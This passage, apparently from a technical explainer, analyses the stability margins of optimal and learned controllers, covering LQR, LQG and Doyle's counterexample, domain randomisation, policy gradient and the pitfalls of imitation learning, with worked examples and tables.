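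0 = min over u of [l + ru² + V′(f + gu)].

This is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation*. With a linear plant and quadratic l it reduces to the Riccati equation. The bracket is a parabola in u, and its lowest point gives the optimal law k(x):

V′g = −2rk.

Putting k back into the equation gives V′f = rk² − l. Now let a fault multiply every action by a factor κ. The value function then changes at the rate

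dV/dt = V′f + κV′gk = −l − (2κ − 1)rk².

When κ is at least 1/2, neither term is positive, and the first is negative everywhere except at the target. V therefore keeps falling, like the energy of a damped spring. Control engineers call such a function a *Lyapunov function*, and finding one proves stability. The full theorem requires κ to be slightly above 1/2 and V not to fall back towards zero far from the target, since the state could otherwise drift away while V fell. If there are several actions, each with a separate squared penalty, each may have its own factor.

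Nothing in this argument used a linear f. As an example, add a cubic term to the one-state plant from earlier:

dx/dt = x + x³ + u, with l = 3x² and r = 1.

The HJB equation is now a quadratic in V′, and solving it gives

k(x) = −x(1 + x² + √((1 + x²)² + 3)).

Close to the target, this is approximately the linear law u = −3x. At x = 2 it commands a correction of 20.6 units, compared with 6 under the linear law. The smallest safe factor is 1/3 for small deviations and rises towards 1/2 for large ones. If the motor delivers only 45% of the command, the state still returns from anywhere within 1.21 of the target but diverges from anywhere beyond. No figure below 1/2 would hold for all starting states, so the guarantee cannot be improved on this plant.

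The theorem also covers plants subject to random shocks. If the shocks fade as the state nears the target, the state still converges to it with probability one. If they never fade, no control law can hold the state still, and the theorem guarantees only that no trajectory diverges to infinity, although excursions can be arbitrarily large.

The margins require a fully measured state even when the system is linear. Doyle found no guaranteed margin for linear loops in which the state is not fully measured. Tsitsiklis and Athans left noisy measurements to later research.

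### A steeper penalty, or an action that fades

Suppose the cost penalises u²ⁿ instead of u². The same steps as before give

dV/dt = −l − (2nκ − 2n + 1)ru²ⁿ, evaluated at u = k(x),

which is certain to be negative only when κ is at least 1 − 1/(2n). A fourth power raises the lowest safe factor from 1/2 to 3/4, and a tenth power raises it to 0.9. Tsitsiklis and Athans derive this formula and observe that harsher penalties on large actions leave less room for weak ones.

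The plant dx/dt = x + u illustrates this loss of tolerance. If deviations carry almost no weight, the optimal law for a u² control cost applies twice the action needed to cancel the growth, while the optimal law for u⁴ applies only four thirds of it. A high power of u also smoothly approximates a hard limit, because the penalty is small below one unit and very large above it. An operator who encodes a limit on control effort this way therefore gets a controller that tolerates very little weakening of a motor.

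A plant that is not control-affine can have the same effect. For example, if the action is the pressure driving flow through a valve, the flow grows with the square root of the action. Penalising the square of the pressure then amounts to penalising the fourth power of the flow. The flow must stay above 3/4 of its intended value, so the pressure must stay above 9/16 of its own, which is again a stricter limit than 1/2.

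Tolerance of unlimited increases in gain requires a weaker condition than control-affine dynamics. At any given state, if increasing an action pushes V in one direction, increasing it further must never push V back. Tsitsiklis and Athans call this assumption crucial and conclude from their proof that it cannot be weakened much. A motor whose torque levels off at a maximum satisfies it, but a wing does not, because its lift falls once its angle to the air is steep enough to stall it.

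A crude stall model is dx/dt = x + 2u/(1 + u²). The action u has its greatest effect at a magnitude of 1, and larger actions have less effect. An optimal law keeps u between −1 and 1, because a larger action would incur a higher control penalty for less effect. From x = 0.5, it must command an action of magnitude at least 0.27 to bring the state back. Multiplying any such command by 14 raises the magnitude above 3.73, where the action's effect is too small to offset the growth. The state then runs away because the controller pushes far too hard, though in the right direction.

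### Value functions that are only nearly right

Kim, Todorovski and colleagues (2026) write in *Global Exponential and Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a 3D Nonholonomic Vehicle* that the HJB equation is analytically intractable in all but a few special cases, and that it is hard even for a wheeled robot with three state variables. Designers therefore approximate V.

One classical method builds V as a power series. LQR gives the quadratic term, and Glad (2013), in *Nonlinear control*, obtains each higher term from linear equations. For the cubic plant, the first two terms are V ≈ 3x² + 0.75x⁴, which give the law u = −3x − 1.5x³. At full strength, this law returns the state to the target from any starting point. At half strength, it does so only from within 1.41 of the target, while the exact law at half strength still works from any starting point. According to *Robustness of nonlinear state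 feedback. A survey* (1987), truncating the series generally preserves the robustness, but only in a smaller part of the state space, which the designer can compute.

The same calculation applies to a value function that a neural network has learned. Write V̂ for the learned function and let the policy be k̂ = −V̂′g/(2r), the recipe from the proof. The *residual* e(x) is what remains when V̂ goes into the HJB equation in place of V:

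e = l + V̂′f − rk̂².

Repeating the proof with this extra term gives

dV̂/dt = e − l − (2κ − 1)rk̂².

The proof works only where the residual e is smaller than l + (2κ − 1)rk̂². In the truncated series, e is 0.75x⁶. At half strength (κ = 1/2), the bound reduces to l = 3x², and e exceeds it beyond x = 1.41, exactly where the loop stops returning to the origin. At full strength (κ = 1), e never exceeds the bound.

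With a learned V̂, the proof is more likely to fail near the target. Both l and k̂² shrink there with the square of the deviation, but a network's error need not shrink. For the linear plant with K = 3 and a constant residual of 0.01, the proof fails within 0.029 of the target at full strength and within 0.058 at half strength. The state comes at least that close, but may then settle near the target without reaching it or keep moving around it. That may be good enough for a robot arm, but convergence to the target itself requires a residual that vanishes at least as fast as the square of the deviation. A low average residual over the training states does not establish this, because the residual can still be too large in some region.

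Many reinforcement learning methods train the policy as a separate network instead of computing it from V̂. If that network outputs k̂ + d, the rate dV̂/dt gains another term, −2κrk̂d. Suppose V̂ is exact and the plant is again the linear one with K = 3. With the motor at full strength, V̂ is certain to fall only if |d| stays below 2|x|, so the policy's error must also vanish at the target. A network that is always 0.1 too high leaves the state 0.05 away from the target. An error proportional to the action is easier to tolerate. A network that always outputs 80% of k̂ uses up part of the gain margin, and the guarantee then holds only if the motor loses no more than 37.5% of its strength.

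These inequalities have to hold at every state. Test runs cannot confirm this, but some programs can check similar conditions for a neural network over a whole region.

### Kinks and cliffs

V is often not smooth, even in simple tasks. For example, a robot facing a post can pass it on the left or the right. Where the two routes have equal cost, the slope of V jumps, so the HJB equation does not hold in the ordinary sense. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1984) suggest in the journal version of their paper, *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable Nonlinear Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, that the margins may still hold. This is plausible for the post because V is the lower of two smooth functions, one for each route. It falls on both sides of the kink and does not jump when the robot crosses it.

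Contact can make V jump, which is more serious than a kink. A leg about to clear a kerb by a millimetre is in almost the same state as one about to clip it and stumble. A slightly weak motor may therefore carry the leg across the jump to the side where V is higher, and the formula for dV/dt applies on either side of the jump but not across it. On such a plant the proof does not establish that any factor other than 1 is safe, not even 0.99. V can jump for the same reason in plants that switch between modes, for instance when a small loss of speed makes a gearbox change down halfway up a hill.

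### Linearisation and the region of attraction

Most engineers who use LQR on a nonlinear plant never touch the HJB equation. They *linearise*: they replace the plant near the target by the linear one with the same slopes, and design for that. For the cubic plant this means dropping x³, which gives u = −3x. On the real plant the closed loop is then

dx/dt = x³ − 2x.

The linear term is larger than the cubic term for deviations below √2, about 1.41, and smaller above it. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to the target, here those between −1.41 and 1.41. Inside this region the linear law performs respectably, with a cost of 4.16 from x = 1, against 3.80 for the exact law. From x = 1.5, which is outside the region, the state reaches infinity in 0.55 seconds, which the lecture notes by Glad call a finite escape time. In a real machine,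 something would break or the model would stop applying before then.

A linear margin describes arbitrarily small deviations, so it does not measure the size of the region of attraction. Any gain factor κ above 1/3 stabilises the linearised plant. On the real plant, the region has radius √(3κ − 1), which is 0.71 at κ = 0.5 and only 0.14 at κ = 0.34. The loop is stable at both values, but at κ = 0.34 a modest disturbance is enough to push the state out of the region.

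Glad shows that the nonlinear loop always has some gain margin if the linearised closed loop is stable, and that without this condition a regulator can be stable yet tolerate no change in gain. Two simple plants illustrate the second case. The first follows dx₁/dt = x₁ + u₁ with u₁ = −x₁ − x₁³, and the second follows dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u₂ with u₂ = x₂ − x₂³. Both closed loops reduce to dx/dt = −x³, so the state returns to zero from any starting point, though slowly. Tests at the nominal gain would therefore reveal no problem, but lowering both actions by 1% makes x₁ settle about 0.1 away from zero, and raising them by 1% does the same to x₂.

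Saturation separates margin and region most sharply. Let the motor in the simplest unstable plant have a maximum output of 1:

dx/dt = x + sat(u),

where sat(u) equals u between −1 and 1 and stays at the nearer limit outside. Beyond x = 1 the growth exceeds anything the motor can deliver, so the state is lost whatever the policy commands. Below 1, any law u = −Kx with K above 1 brings it back. The region of attraction is therefore the interval from −1 to 1, for K = 3 and for K = 300 alike, although in the linear model both gains could rise without limit. Tsitsiklis and Athans do not cover the states outside it, because no optimal law with a finite cost exists there.

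Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, treats a nonlinear element in the loop as a gain that varies with the size of the signal, and notes that a saturating element cannot deliver more than half of a command that is too large. It can for small commands. With K = 3, the saturated motor delivers more than half of the commanded input when x is below 2/3, and more than a third, which is all this plant needs, when x is below 1. The linear margin thus recovers the whole region, but only because the designer knows the limit and includes it. Lehtomaki complains that models seldom come with the range of inputs for which they hold, since there is "no 'truth in modelling' law in systems theory".

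The pole on its motor also has such a limit. If the motor cannot exceed the 5 newton-metres used in Bryson's rule, the linear model allows recovery from rest only for leans below 0.51 radians, or 29 degrees. A pole that passes the upright at more than about 1.6 radians per second also cannot be recovered.

Linearising around a moving path instead of a fixed target carries a further risk that errors can grow along the path. An exercise by Glad uses dx/dt = x² from x = 1, which reaches 1,000 after 0.999 seconds. For a start of 1.001, the linearised equation predicts 2,000 at that time, but the true value is 1,001,000. Linearisation errors are much less of a problem on paths where nearby trajectories converge. For any plant without simple equations, tests are needed to find out which kind of path it has. This includes the transformer layers that some researchers linearise to steer language models.

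### Lag in a nonlinear loop

Kim and colleagues write that the phase margin belongs to the frequency domain and "does not extend to nonlinear systems". Four decades earlier, Tsitsiklis and Athans had claimed a 60-degree phase margin for nonlinear systems, but they meant something different by the term.

The phase margin of a linear loop is measured at the frequency where a sine wave returns with its original amplitude. A nonlinear loop has no such frequency, because it changes the sine wave into another shape that depends on the wave's amplitude. In this sense, Kim and colleagues are right.

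Tsitsiklis and Athans instead place an extra component between the policy and the plant, which turns the whole history of commands k into the actions u that arrive. Integrating dV/dt over time gives

V(end) − V(start) = −∫ l dt − r ∫ (2ku − k²) dt.

The proof works if the running total of 2ku − k² stays above zero by a small margin. For a component that rescales and delays each sine wave separately, this holds when the real part of its response exceeds 1/2 at every frequency, which is the same condition as in linear loops. A pure lag meets this condition up to 60 degrees. The 60-degree figure therefore limits what one may insert into the loop, whatever the plant. It does not measure how much lag a particular loop could tolerate.

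Kim and colleagues replace the phase margin with much the same condition. They allow the action to pass through a distortion made of a constant gain plus a *passive* component, one that never returns more energy than it has received. The gain must be at least 1/2 if the plant has drift. A linear component whose real part exceeds 1/2 fits this description because it equals a gain of 1/2 plus a passive component.

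The 60-degree guarantee covers no time delay, however short, because every delay causes more than 60 degrees of phase lag at high enough frequencies. A delay of 20 milliseconds passes that limit at about 8 cycles per second. The guarantee doesn't cover motors either, because every motor's response fades for fast commands. This hardly matters in a linear loop, where the engineer can calculate the longest safe delay separately. In the nonlinear cubic plant, however, the exact optimal law brings the state back from any starting point only if it acts without delay. If its first action arrives 20 milliseconds late, every state that starts more than 4.95 from the target reaches infinity before the action begins.

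Designers who want to cover neglected motor dynamics need other tools. Hamzi and Praly (2001) distinguish two main approaches. The first, used by Glad and by Tsitsiklis and Athans, tracks energy-like quantities through the loop. The second, the small-gain approach, limits how much the neglected part can amplify a signal as it travels around the loop.

### Costs that follow from the controller

Because the HJB equation is hard to solve, some designers use *inverse optimal control*, which Kalman first posed as a problem for linear plants in the 1960s. They start with a stabilising law and a Lyapunov function, then look for a cost that a version of the law minimises.

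Take the cubic plant again. The law u = −2x − x³ cancels the cubic term and leaves dx/dt = −x, with V = x² as a Lyapunov function. Now double it, to u = −4x − 2x³. The doubled law turns out to be exactly optimal for the cost

∫ [2x² + u²/(4 + 2x²)] dt,

and V = x² is its value function, as one can confirm by substitution into the HJB equation. The lower limit of 1/2 is no mystery here. Halving the action restores the law that the designer started from, and that law was already stable.

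In LQR the operator sets the weights and the control law follows from them. The method gives this up, which matters for a template. In this example the algebra forces the weight on effort to fall from 1/4 at the target to 1/12 at x = 2, although no operator asked for effort to be penalized less with distance. The argument about lag also fails when the weight on effort varies with the state, because it assumes the same r throughout the integral.

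Kim and colleagues narrow the gap somewhat. Their plant is an underwater vehicle or aircraft that can drive forwards, pitch and yaw but cannot slip sideways, and that has to reach a given position and orientation. One of their designs has a quadratic penalty on the inputs and a state penalty close to a quadratic form that the designer prescribes. The vehicle model has no drift, so the vehicle stays put when all inputs are zero. In the formula for dV/dt this forces l = rk², so the rate becomes −2κrk² and every positive factor κ is safe. With a motor at 5% of its strength, the vehicle would still reach its target, but later.

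They also build input limits into the penalty by letting it rise without bound as an input nears its maximum. With the penalties u²ⁿ, a steeper penalty reduced the tolerance of a plant whose state grows without control. The vehicle has no such growth to overcome, so it keeps its full margin. A version for craft that cannot reverse also keeps the margin, but in simulation it covers the last distance to the target more slowly.

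In many safety designs, a nominal controller does the job and an override corrects it only when it is about to leave a set of safe states. The nominal controller could be a trained network. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, asked whether the sum of the two inherits the usual gain margin when the override is inverse optimal. ("ISSf" stands for input-to-state safe: bounded disturbances can push the plant only a bounded distance out of the safe set.) The cost in this case penalises departures from the nominal action, and not the action itself, so the standard proof does not apply. The answer depends on what happens at the boundary of the safe set:

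| Drift at the boundary | Nominal controller at the boundary | Factors that keep the plant safe |
|---|---|---|
| pushes outwards | pushes outwards | 1/2 and above |
| pushes outwards | pushes inwards | 1 and above |
| pushes inwards | pushes outwards | 1/2 to 1 |

The middle row pairs a well-behaved nominal controller with no tolerance for a weak motor. Suppose the drift pushes outwards at rate 1 and the nominal controller pushes back at exactly 1. The plant stays on the boundary, so the override adds no correction. If the motor loses 1% of its strength, the plant drifts out. When the drift and the nominal controller both push outwards, the override must supply all the inward push, and because inverse optimality doubles its effort, it pushes harder than necessary. In the last row, the danger comes from a motor that is too strong, which amplifies the bad nominal action along with the correction.

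Even within these limits, a changed gain leaves the safe set only locally attractive, so the plant returns to it after a small push but may not after a large one. Lyu and colleagues fix both problems with a stronger override. It restores the full range from 1/2 upwards without requiring knowledge of which row applies, and it returns the plant to the safe set from any state, but it uses more control effort.

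## Hidden states and unknown dynamics

In every example so far, the policy acted on the true state and the designer knew the plant's equations. Learned agents often lack both the true state and the equations. A camera gives the position of an object but not its speed, and training data contain only samples of how the plant behaved. Even a linear plant can lose almost all of its tolerance when the controller lacks information, whereas the exact optimal law for the strongly nonlinear cubic plant still works at half strength.

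### Acting on an estimate

When noisy sensors measure only part of the state, engineers usually add a *Kalman filter*, a simulation of the plant that runs alongside the real one and uses the measurements to correct itself. If the plant follows dx/dt = Ax + Bu plus random disturbances, and the measurement y is Cx plus sensor noise, the estimate x̂ follows

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂).

The first two terms predict the motion, and the last corrects the prediction by comparing it with the measurement. The filter gain L comes from a second Riccati equation, in which noise intensities replace the cost weights. Stronger disturbances raise L, and noisier sensors lower it.

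The *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller applies the LQR gain to this estimate, u = −Kx̂. If the noise is Gaussian, no other controller with the same measurements has a lower expected cost. By the separation principle, the designer can calculate K without considering the sensors and L without considering the cost.

The separation requires an exact model. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error, and suppose that a faulty motor multiplies every action by g while the filter still assumes the full action. Leaving out the noise,

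de/dt = (A − LC)e + (g − 1)Bu.

At g = 1 the last term vanishes, and the error decays to zero whatever the controller does. At any other g, each action disturbs the estimate, which then determines the next action. This creates a second feedback loop that the LQR proof does not cover.

The plant dx/dt = x + u shows the effect. With K = 3 and a measured state, the loop stays stable for any g above 1/3. With a filter gain of 3, which suits disturbances three times as intense as the sensor noise, g must exceed 5/9. As both gains approach 2, their lower limit, this threshold rises to 3/4. The guarantee of stability for any g above 1/2 therefore fails even with one state, though this loop still tolerates any increase in gain.

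### Doyle's counterexample

A weaker guarantee might have survived, such as a tolerance of 10% in either direction. Doyle settled the question in 1978 with a two-page note whose whole abstract is "There are none." His plant has two states and one action:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w.

The disturbance w has intensity σ and hits both states equally. The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The cost penalises (x₁ + x₂)² with weight q and u² with weight 1. The two Riccati equations then give

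u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q),

and a filter that adds d times the measurement error to both estimates, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

For q = σ = 1,000, both f and d are about 33.7. If the policy could read the true state, the loop would be stable for every gain factor above 0.06. With the filter, it is stable only for factors between 0.973 and 1.0009.

The upper limit comes from an error in the filter's estimate when the motor delivers slightly too much. If the controller holds a constant action u, the surplus (g − 1)u enters only the second state, but the filter is designed for disturbances that enter both states at once. Setting de/dt to zero shows that the estimate of x₁ + x₂ is then wrong by d(g − 1)u. The true x₁ + x₂ is zero in this steady condition, so the control law responds only to the error and commands fd(g − 1)u. Since fd is about 1,135, a surplus of 0.088% produces a command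 equal to u, which sustains the wrong action. With any larger surplus, the action grows.

Raising q and σ makes fd arbitrarily large, so no stability margin, however small, holds for every LQG controller. Raising q narrows the gain and phase margins in Doyle's example, whereas it widened both for the one-state plant with a measured state. Doyle observed that engineers had often reduced the weight on control effort or assumed stronger disturbances, hoping to make a loop less sensitive, but both steps make this loop more sensitive.

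### Training with a hidden state

A reinforcement learner whose reward is the negative LQG cost has the LQG controller as its best policy. Successful training on Doyle's plant should therefore produce a fragile controller, and Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) confirmed that it does in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They converted the plant to 0.1-second time steps and trained a linear policy with a memory of two numbers and four adjustable parameters, enough to represent the LQG optimum. They took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points. They calculated rewards and gradients exactly, as if they had unlimited data, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the result.

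| | Average cost | Safe gain factors | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG controller | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best learned policy | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

The learned policy had a cost 8.3% above the optimum, and a motor 1.1% too strong would destabilise it. It is slightly more robust than the optimal controller because it was not fully optimised. Further training would lower its cost and presumably bring its stability margins closer to those of the optimal controller.

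The reward was also a poor indicator of robustness for a second plant, a simplified flexible aircraft. Across 25 training runs, the costs differed by at most 13%, but the disk margins ranged from about 1% to 31% in gain tolerance. The policies were too simple to represent the LQG optimum, so limiting the policy class did not reliably prevent fragility either.

Training with stronger random disturbances, an obvious remedy, makes the margins on Doyle's plant smaller. The size of a disturbance does not depend on the action, and the best response to stronger disturbances is to correct harder. But the effect of a wrong gain factor grows with the action, so a controller that corrects harder also amplifies the error.

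Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the action by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. They drew a new factor for each batch of data and tried values of b up to 0.4. On both plants, a larger b gave larger disk margins but a higher cost when there were no errors. A policy that fails at a factor of 0.9 accumulates an enormous cost whenever the draw is near 0.9, so its average cost is high. Their evidence is numerical, and they left the theory to later work.

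They also considered changing the reward. Lowering the weight on the state would make Doyle's loop more robust, but they warn that such changes can be counter-intuitive in more complex problems. With random scaling, the designer keeps the weights unchanged and specifies separately which errors the policy must tolerate.

### Randomising the plant

Scaling the action at random is a special case of *domain randomisation*, which trains a policy in many variants of a simulator so that it also works on the real machine. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) describes how roboticists typically vary masses, geometries and scaling factors, along with textures and lighting if the robot uses a camera. They usually draw new values for each training episode.

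*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) formalises domain randomization for LQR. It represents uncertainty about the plant as a distribution over the matrices A and B. The designer looks for the single gain K with the lowest average cost among the gains that stabilise every plant in the distribution. The paper has to assume that at least one such gain exists, which is true when the plants are similar enough.

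Suppose the input gain g in the discrete plant x⁺ = 2x + gu can lie anywhere between 1 − b and 1 + b. For any stabilising feedback gain, the largest value of g that keeps the system stable is three times the smallest, so a single feedback gain can stabilise the whole range only if b is below 1/2. Randomising g over a wider range during training leaves the problem without a solution.

In the next example, b = 0.4, all factors are equally likely, and deviation has almost no weight. The table compares the costs of three gains from a starting deviation of 1.

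| Design | Gain K | Cost at g = 1 | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR for g = 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 | infinite | infinite |
| Lowest average cost | 1.83 | 3.45 | 4.85 | 18.0 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.49 | 11.1 |

Randomisation raises the policy's cost on the nominal plant by 15% and keeps it stable for all factors between 0.55 and 1.64. The worst-case design, the conventional choice in robust control, has a 33% higher cost than LQR on the nominal plant but limits the cost at the extremes. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) likewise describes minimising the average, in general terms, as less conservative while still giving stability with high probability. The paper also notes that practitioners rely on complicated schedules of training settings to make the method converge, and it studies convergence for LQR.

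Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed how much data domain randomization needs when the designer estimates the plant from experiments. With a well-chosen distribution over plants, the excess cost eventually shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate. Treating the estimate as exact achieves the same rate. With few data, worst-case design does better because it can stabilise a plant that the designer knows only roughly.

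These four papers treat LQR with a measured state, so they do not prove that random scaling repairs loops like Doyle's. Randomisation also protects only against the kinds of error that are randomised. The Zhang and Fu loop that failed after a 2% error in one coefficient already tolerated any positive scaling of its action, so randomising that scaling would not have revealed the problem.

### Finding the gain from data

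A policy gradient method changes a policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the cost. In LQR the parameters are the entries of K. For the plant x⁺ = 2x + u with a tiny weight on deviation, a gain between 1 and 3 costs K²/((K − 1)(3 − K)) from a starting deviation of 1. This curve has a single flat point, at the LQR gain of 1.5, so a downhill search with small enough steps ends there. Outside the interval the deviation never dies out and the cost is infinite. The search must start from a stabilising gain because there is no slope to follow elsewhere.

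With several states the cost is no longer convex, but policy gradient still works because of a property called *gradient dominance*, which means that the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess cost over the optimum. A search can therefore stall only near the best gain.

If the plant is unknown, the learner has to estimate the gradient from measured costs. One method changes K slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares two runs from the same starting state. This requires a simulator that can repeat a start exactly. *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2024) presents an algorithm that doesn't need repeated starts. It adds noise to the action at one randomly chosen time step, as in REINFORCE, and takes smaller gradient steps as training proceeds. The number of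 cost evaluations it needs to come within ε of the lowest cost is roughly proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the best earlier method without repeated starts. The result requires a controllable plant, a stabilising first gain and a discount factor close to 1.

Most reinforcement learning uses a *discount factor* γ, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. Discounting can remove the stability that LQR otherwise provides. Suppose a plant's deviation grows by 5% per step and γ is 0.9. The discounted cost is finite even with no control, because γᵗ shrinks faster than the squared deviation grows. As the weight on deviation falls towards zero, so does the optimal gain, which leaves the plant unstable.

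Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, therefore assume separately that the optimal gain is stabilising. They study a plant with one state and add a neural network to a known stabilising law. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With one state and no constant terms, the whole policy reduces to two gains, one for positive deviations and one for negative ones. Training still adjusts hundreds of weights, and this changes the two gains differently from a direct search over them.

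They proved that with a wide enough network, suitable random starting weights and small enough steps, it is very probable that every policy during training stabilises the plant and the cost converges to the LQR optimum at a geometric rate. At the optimum, both gains equal the LQR gain, so the network has the same margins as LQR. However, the proof assumes exact gradients calculated from a known model and does not cover sensor noise or a second state.

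In numerical tests, the networks reduced the excess cost faster than direct descent on the gains with the same nominal step size. This is only weak evidence for networks, because their starting weights made the effective step about five times larger. Direct descent with a larger step might have been about as fast.

Policy iteration, another standard method, calculates the cost of the current gain, finds the gain that would be best if that cost applied from the next step onwards, and repeats. On x⁺ = 2x + u, starting from a gain of 2.5, it produces 1.79, 1.54 and 1.501. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that small errors in each round do not accumulate. If the errors are small enough, then from any stabilising start all later gains are stabilising and end up close to the optimum. "Robust" here describes the training procedure, and the policy it finds can still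 be as fragile in use as the LQR law for x⁺ = 10x + u.

### A trained policy and LQR on the same beam

*Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko–Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (Rodrigues, 2026) compares LQR with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The task is to damp the vibrations of a simulated beam by bending its ends. The model is linear, the controller can read the whole state, and a single action has to damp one, two or three vibration modes. The table gives the vibration energy and the squared action, each summed over about 18 seconds.

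| Modes | Controller | Energy | Squared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.067 | 0 |
| 1 | LQR | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| 1 | PPO | 0.009 | 0.126 |
| 2 | None | 0.157 | 0 |
| 2 | LQR | 0.105 | 0.212 |
| 2 | PPO | 0.089 | 0.256 |
| 3 | None | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 | LQR | 2.93 | 5.85 |
| 3 | PPO | 3.05 | 0.86 |

With one mode, PPO left 62% less vibration energy than LQR, and Rodrigues concludes that PPO clearly outperforms LQR. But no policy can beat LQR on a linear plant when performance is measured by the cost LQR minimises, and the two controllers may have been minimising different costs. PPO's reward penalised the energy plus 0.01 times the squared action, but the paper does not give the weights used for LQR. LQR used less effort and left more vibration, as one would expect if its cost weighted effort more heavily. The action limit of 20 cannot explain the difference, because neither controller's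 actions exceeded 1. A fair test would give LQR the weights from PPO's reward.

The result for three modes is more informative because PPO can be judged by its own objective, energy plus 0.01 times the squared action. This total was 3.06 with PPO and 3.00 with no control, so the trained policy did worse than doing nothing. Rodrigues blames the single action, the different speeds of the modes, and a network and training budget that did not grow with the problem. Discounting may also have contributed. The discount factor was 0.99 per 0.01-second step, so energy one second ahead counted for 37% of its value and energy ten seconds ahead for almost nothing. Even with one mode, PPO needed 7.6 seconds to remove 90% of the energy. None of these figures is averaged over repeated training runs.

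### Copying an expert

Imitation learning avoids the search for a good policy, but a copy of an expert is never exact. A small error can take the plant to a state that the recordings do not cover, where the next error may be larger. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied how much these errors can grow under conditions that seem harmless. Their main theorem assumes a smooth, deterministic expert and a plant that is stable both with the expert and without any control. The learner has only recordings of the expert and does not know the plant's equations.

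They proved that for any method that returns smooth policies, there are problems of this kind in which the error in operation exceeds the achievable error on the expert's data by a factor of order 1.05ᴴ, where the horizon H is the number of steps in the task. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The growth stops only at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The result also covers policies with random noise, as long as the noise does not depend on the state. It holds whether the method copies actions, infers a reward from them or uses a reward it already knows.

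The core of the proof is a pair of linear plants, each with its own linear expert. The construction has one adjustable parameter. Setting it to 0.4 gives

| | Plant | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁⁺ = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁; x₂⁺ = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂ | u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂; u₂ = 0.6x₁ |
| 2 | x₁⁺ = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁; x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ + u₂ | u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂; u₂ = 0 |

Both plants are stable without control. When each plant runs with its own expert, x₁ goes to zero in a single step and x₂ shrinks to a fifth of its value.

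If every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, x₁ stays at zero and both experts apply u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. The recordings are then identical for the two plants, so they do not identify which one the learner controls. A linear policy that matches them must have the form u₁ = cx₁ − 0.6x₂, where the data do not determine c. Each step multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + c on the first plant and by c − 0.9 on the second. The first plant is stable only if c lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and the second only if c lies between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of c satisfies both conditions. The best compromise, c = −0.25, lets the deviation grow by 15% per step on either plant, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 within 50 steps.

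A learner can destabilise a plant that is stable by itself. On the first plant, a deviation in x₁ drives x₂ in the opposite direction, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back. The expert's −0.6x₂ term removes this feedback, and its −1.4x₁ term replaces it. The demonstrations contain the −0.6x₂ term but never the −1.4x₁ term. A policy that always outputs zero would keep both plants stable, but it would not match the recordings.

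The proof needs more than linear experts, because a learner can copy the response to x₂ exactly from noiseless recordings, and x₁ then stays at zero. The full construction therefore adds a separate region in which the expert follows an unknown nonlinear function. The learner gets this function slightly wrong and enters the linear region with a small deviation in x₁, which the linear pair then multiplies.

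Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on the full construction. As ordinary imitation proceeded, the error on held-out expert data, the usual measure of training progress, fell while the error in operation rose. A *diffusion policy*, which produces each action by gradually removing noise from a random sample, did better. *Action chunking* helped further. The policy outputs several actions at once, four or eight in one comparison, and carries them out without checking the state in between. A mistake can then affect the policy's choices only once per chunk, and the plant's own stability reduces it between choices. Random actions did worse than the trained policies at first, but their errors did not build up, and by the end they did better than all the trained policies.

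A simpler plant shows why less regular policies can succeed where smooth ones fail. Let x⁺ = ±2x + u, where the learner does not know the sign. Any smooth policy is roughly linear near zero, u = cx, and for one of the two signs it multiplies small deviations by at least 2. A policy that alternates between u = 2x and u = −2x brings the deviation to zero within two steps, whichever sign is correct. A policy with memory can do the same, because the first step reveals the sign. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss also succeeds eventually, though the deviation quadruples with each wrong choice. Engineers usually justify diffusion policies on the grounds that human demonstrators solve a task in several ways, but this example gives a reason to use them even when the expert has only one way.

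Better data are a more reliable remedy. If the recorded states are spread smoothly over a region and the expert stabilises the plant, plain imitation works, and its error grows only in proportion to the horizon. In the linear pair, a single demonstration with nonzero x₁ would reveal the missing coefficient. Without such coverage, every learner that relies on recordings alone can fail on plants that are unstable without control, even if it uses memory and randomness. The error can then double at every step if the plant has enough state variables.

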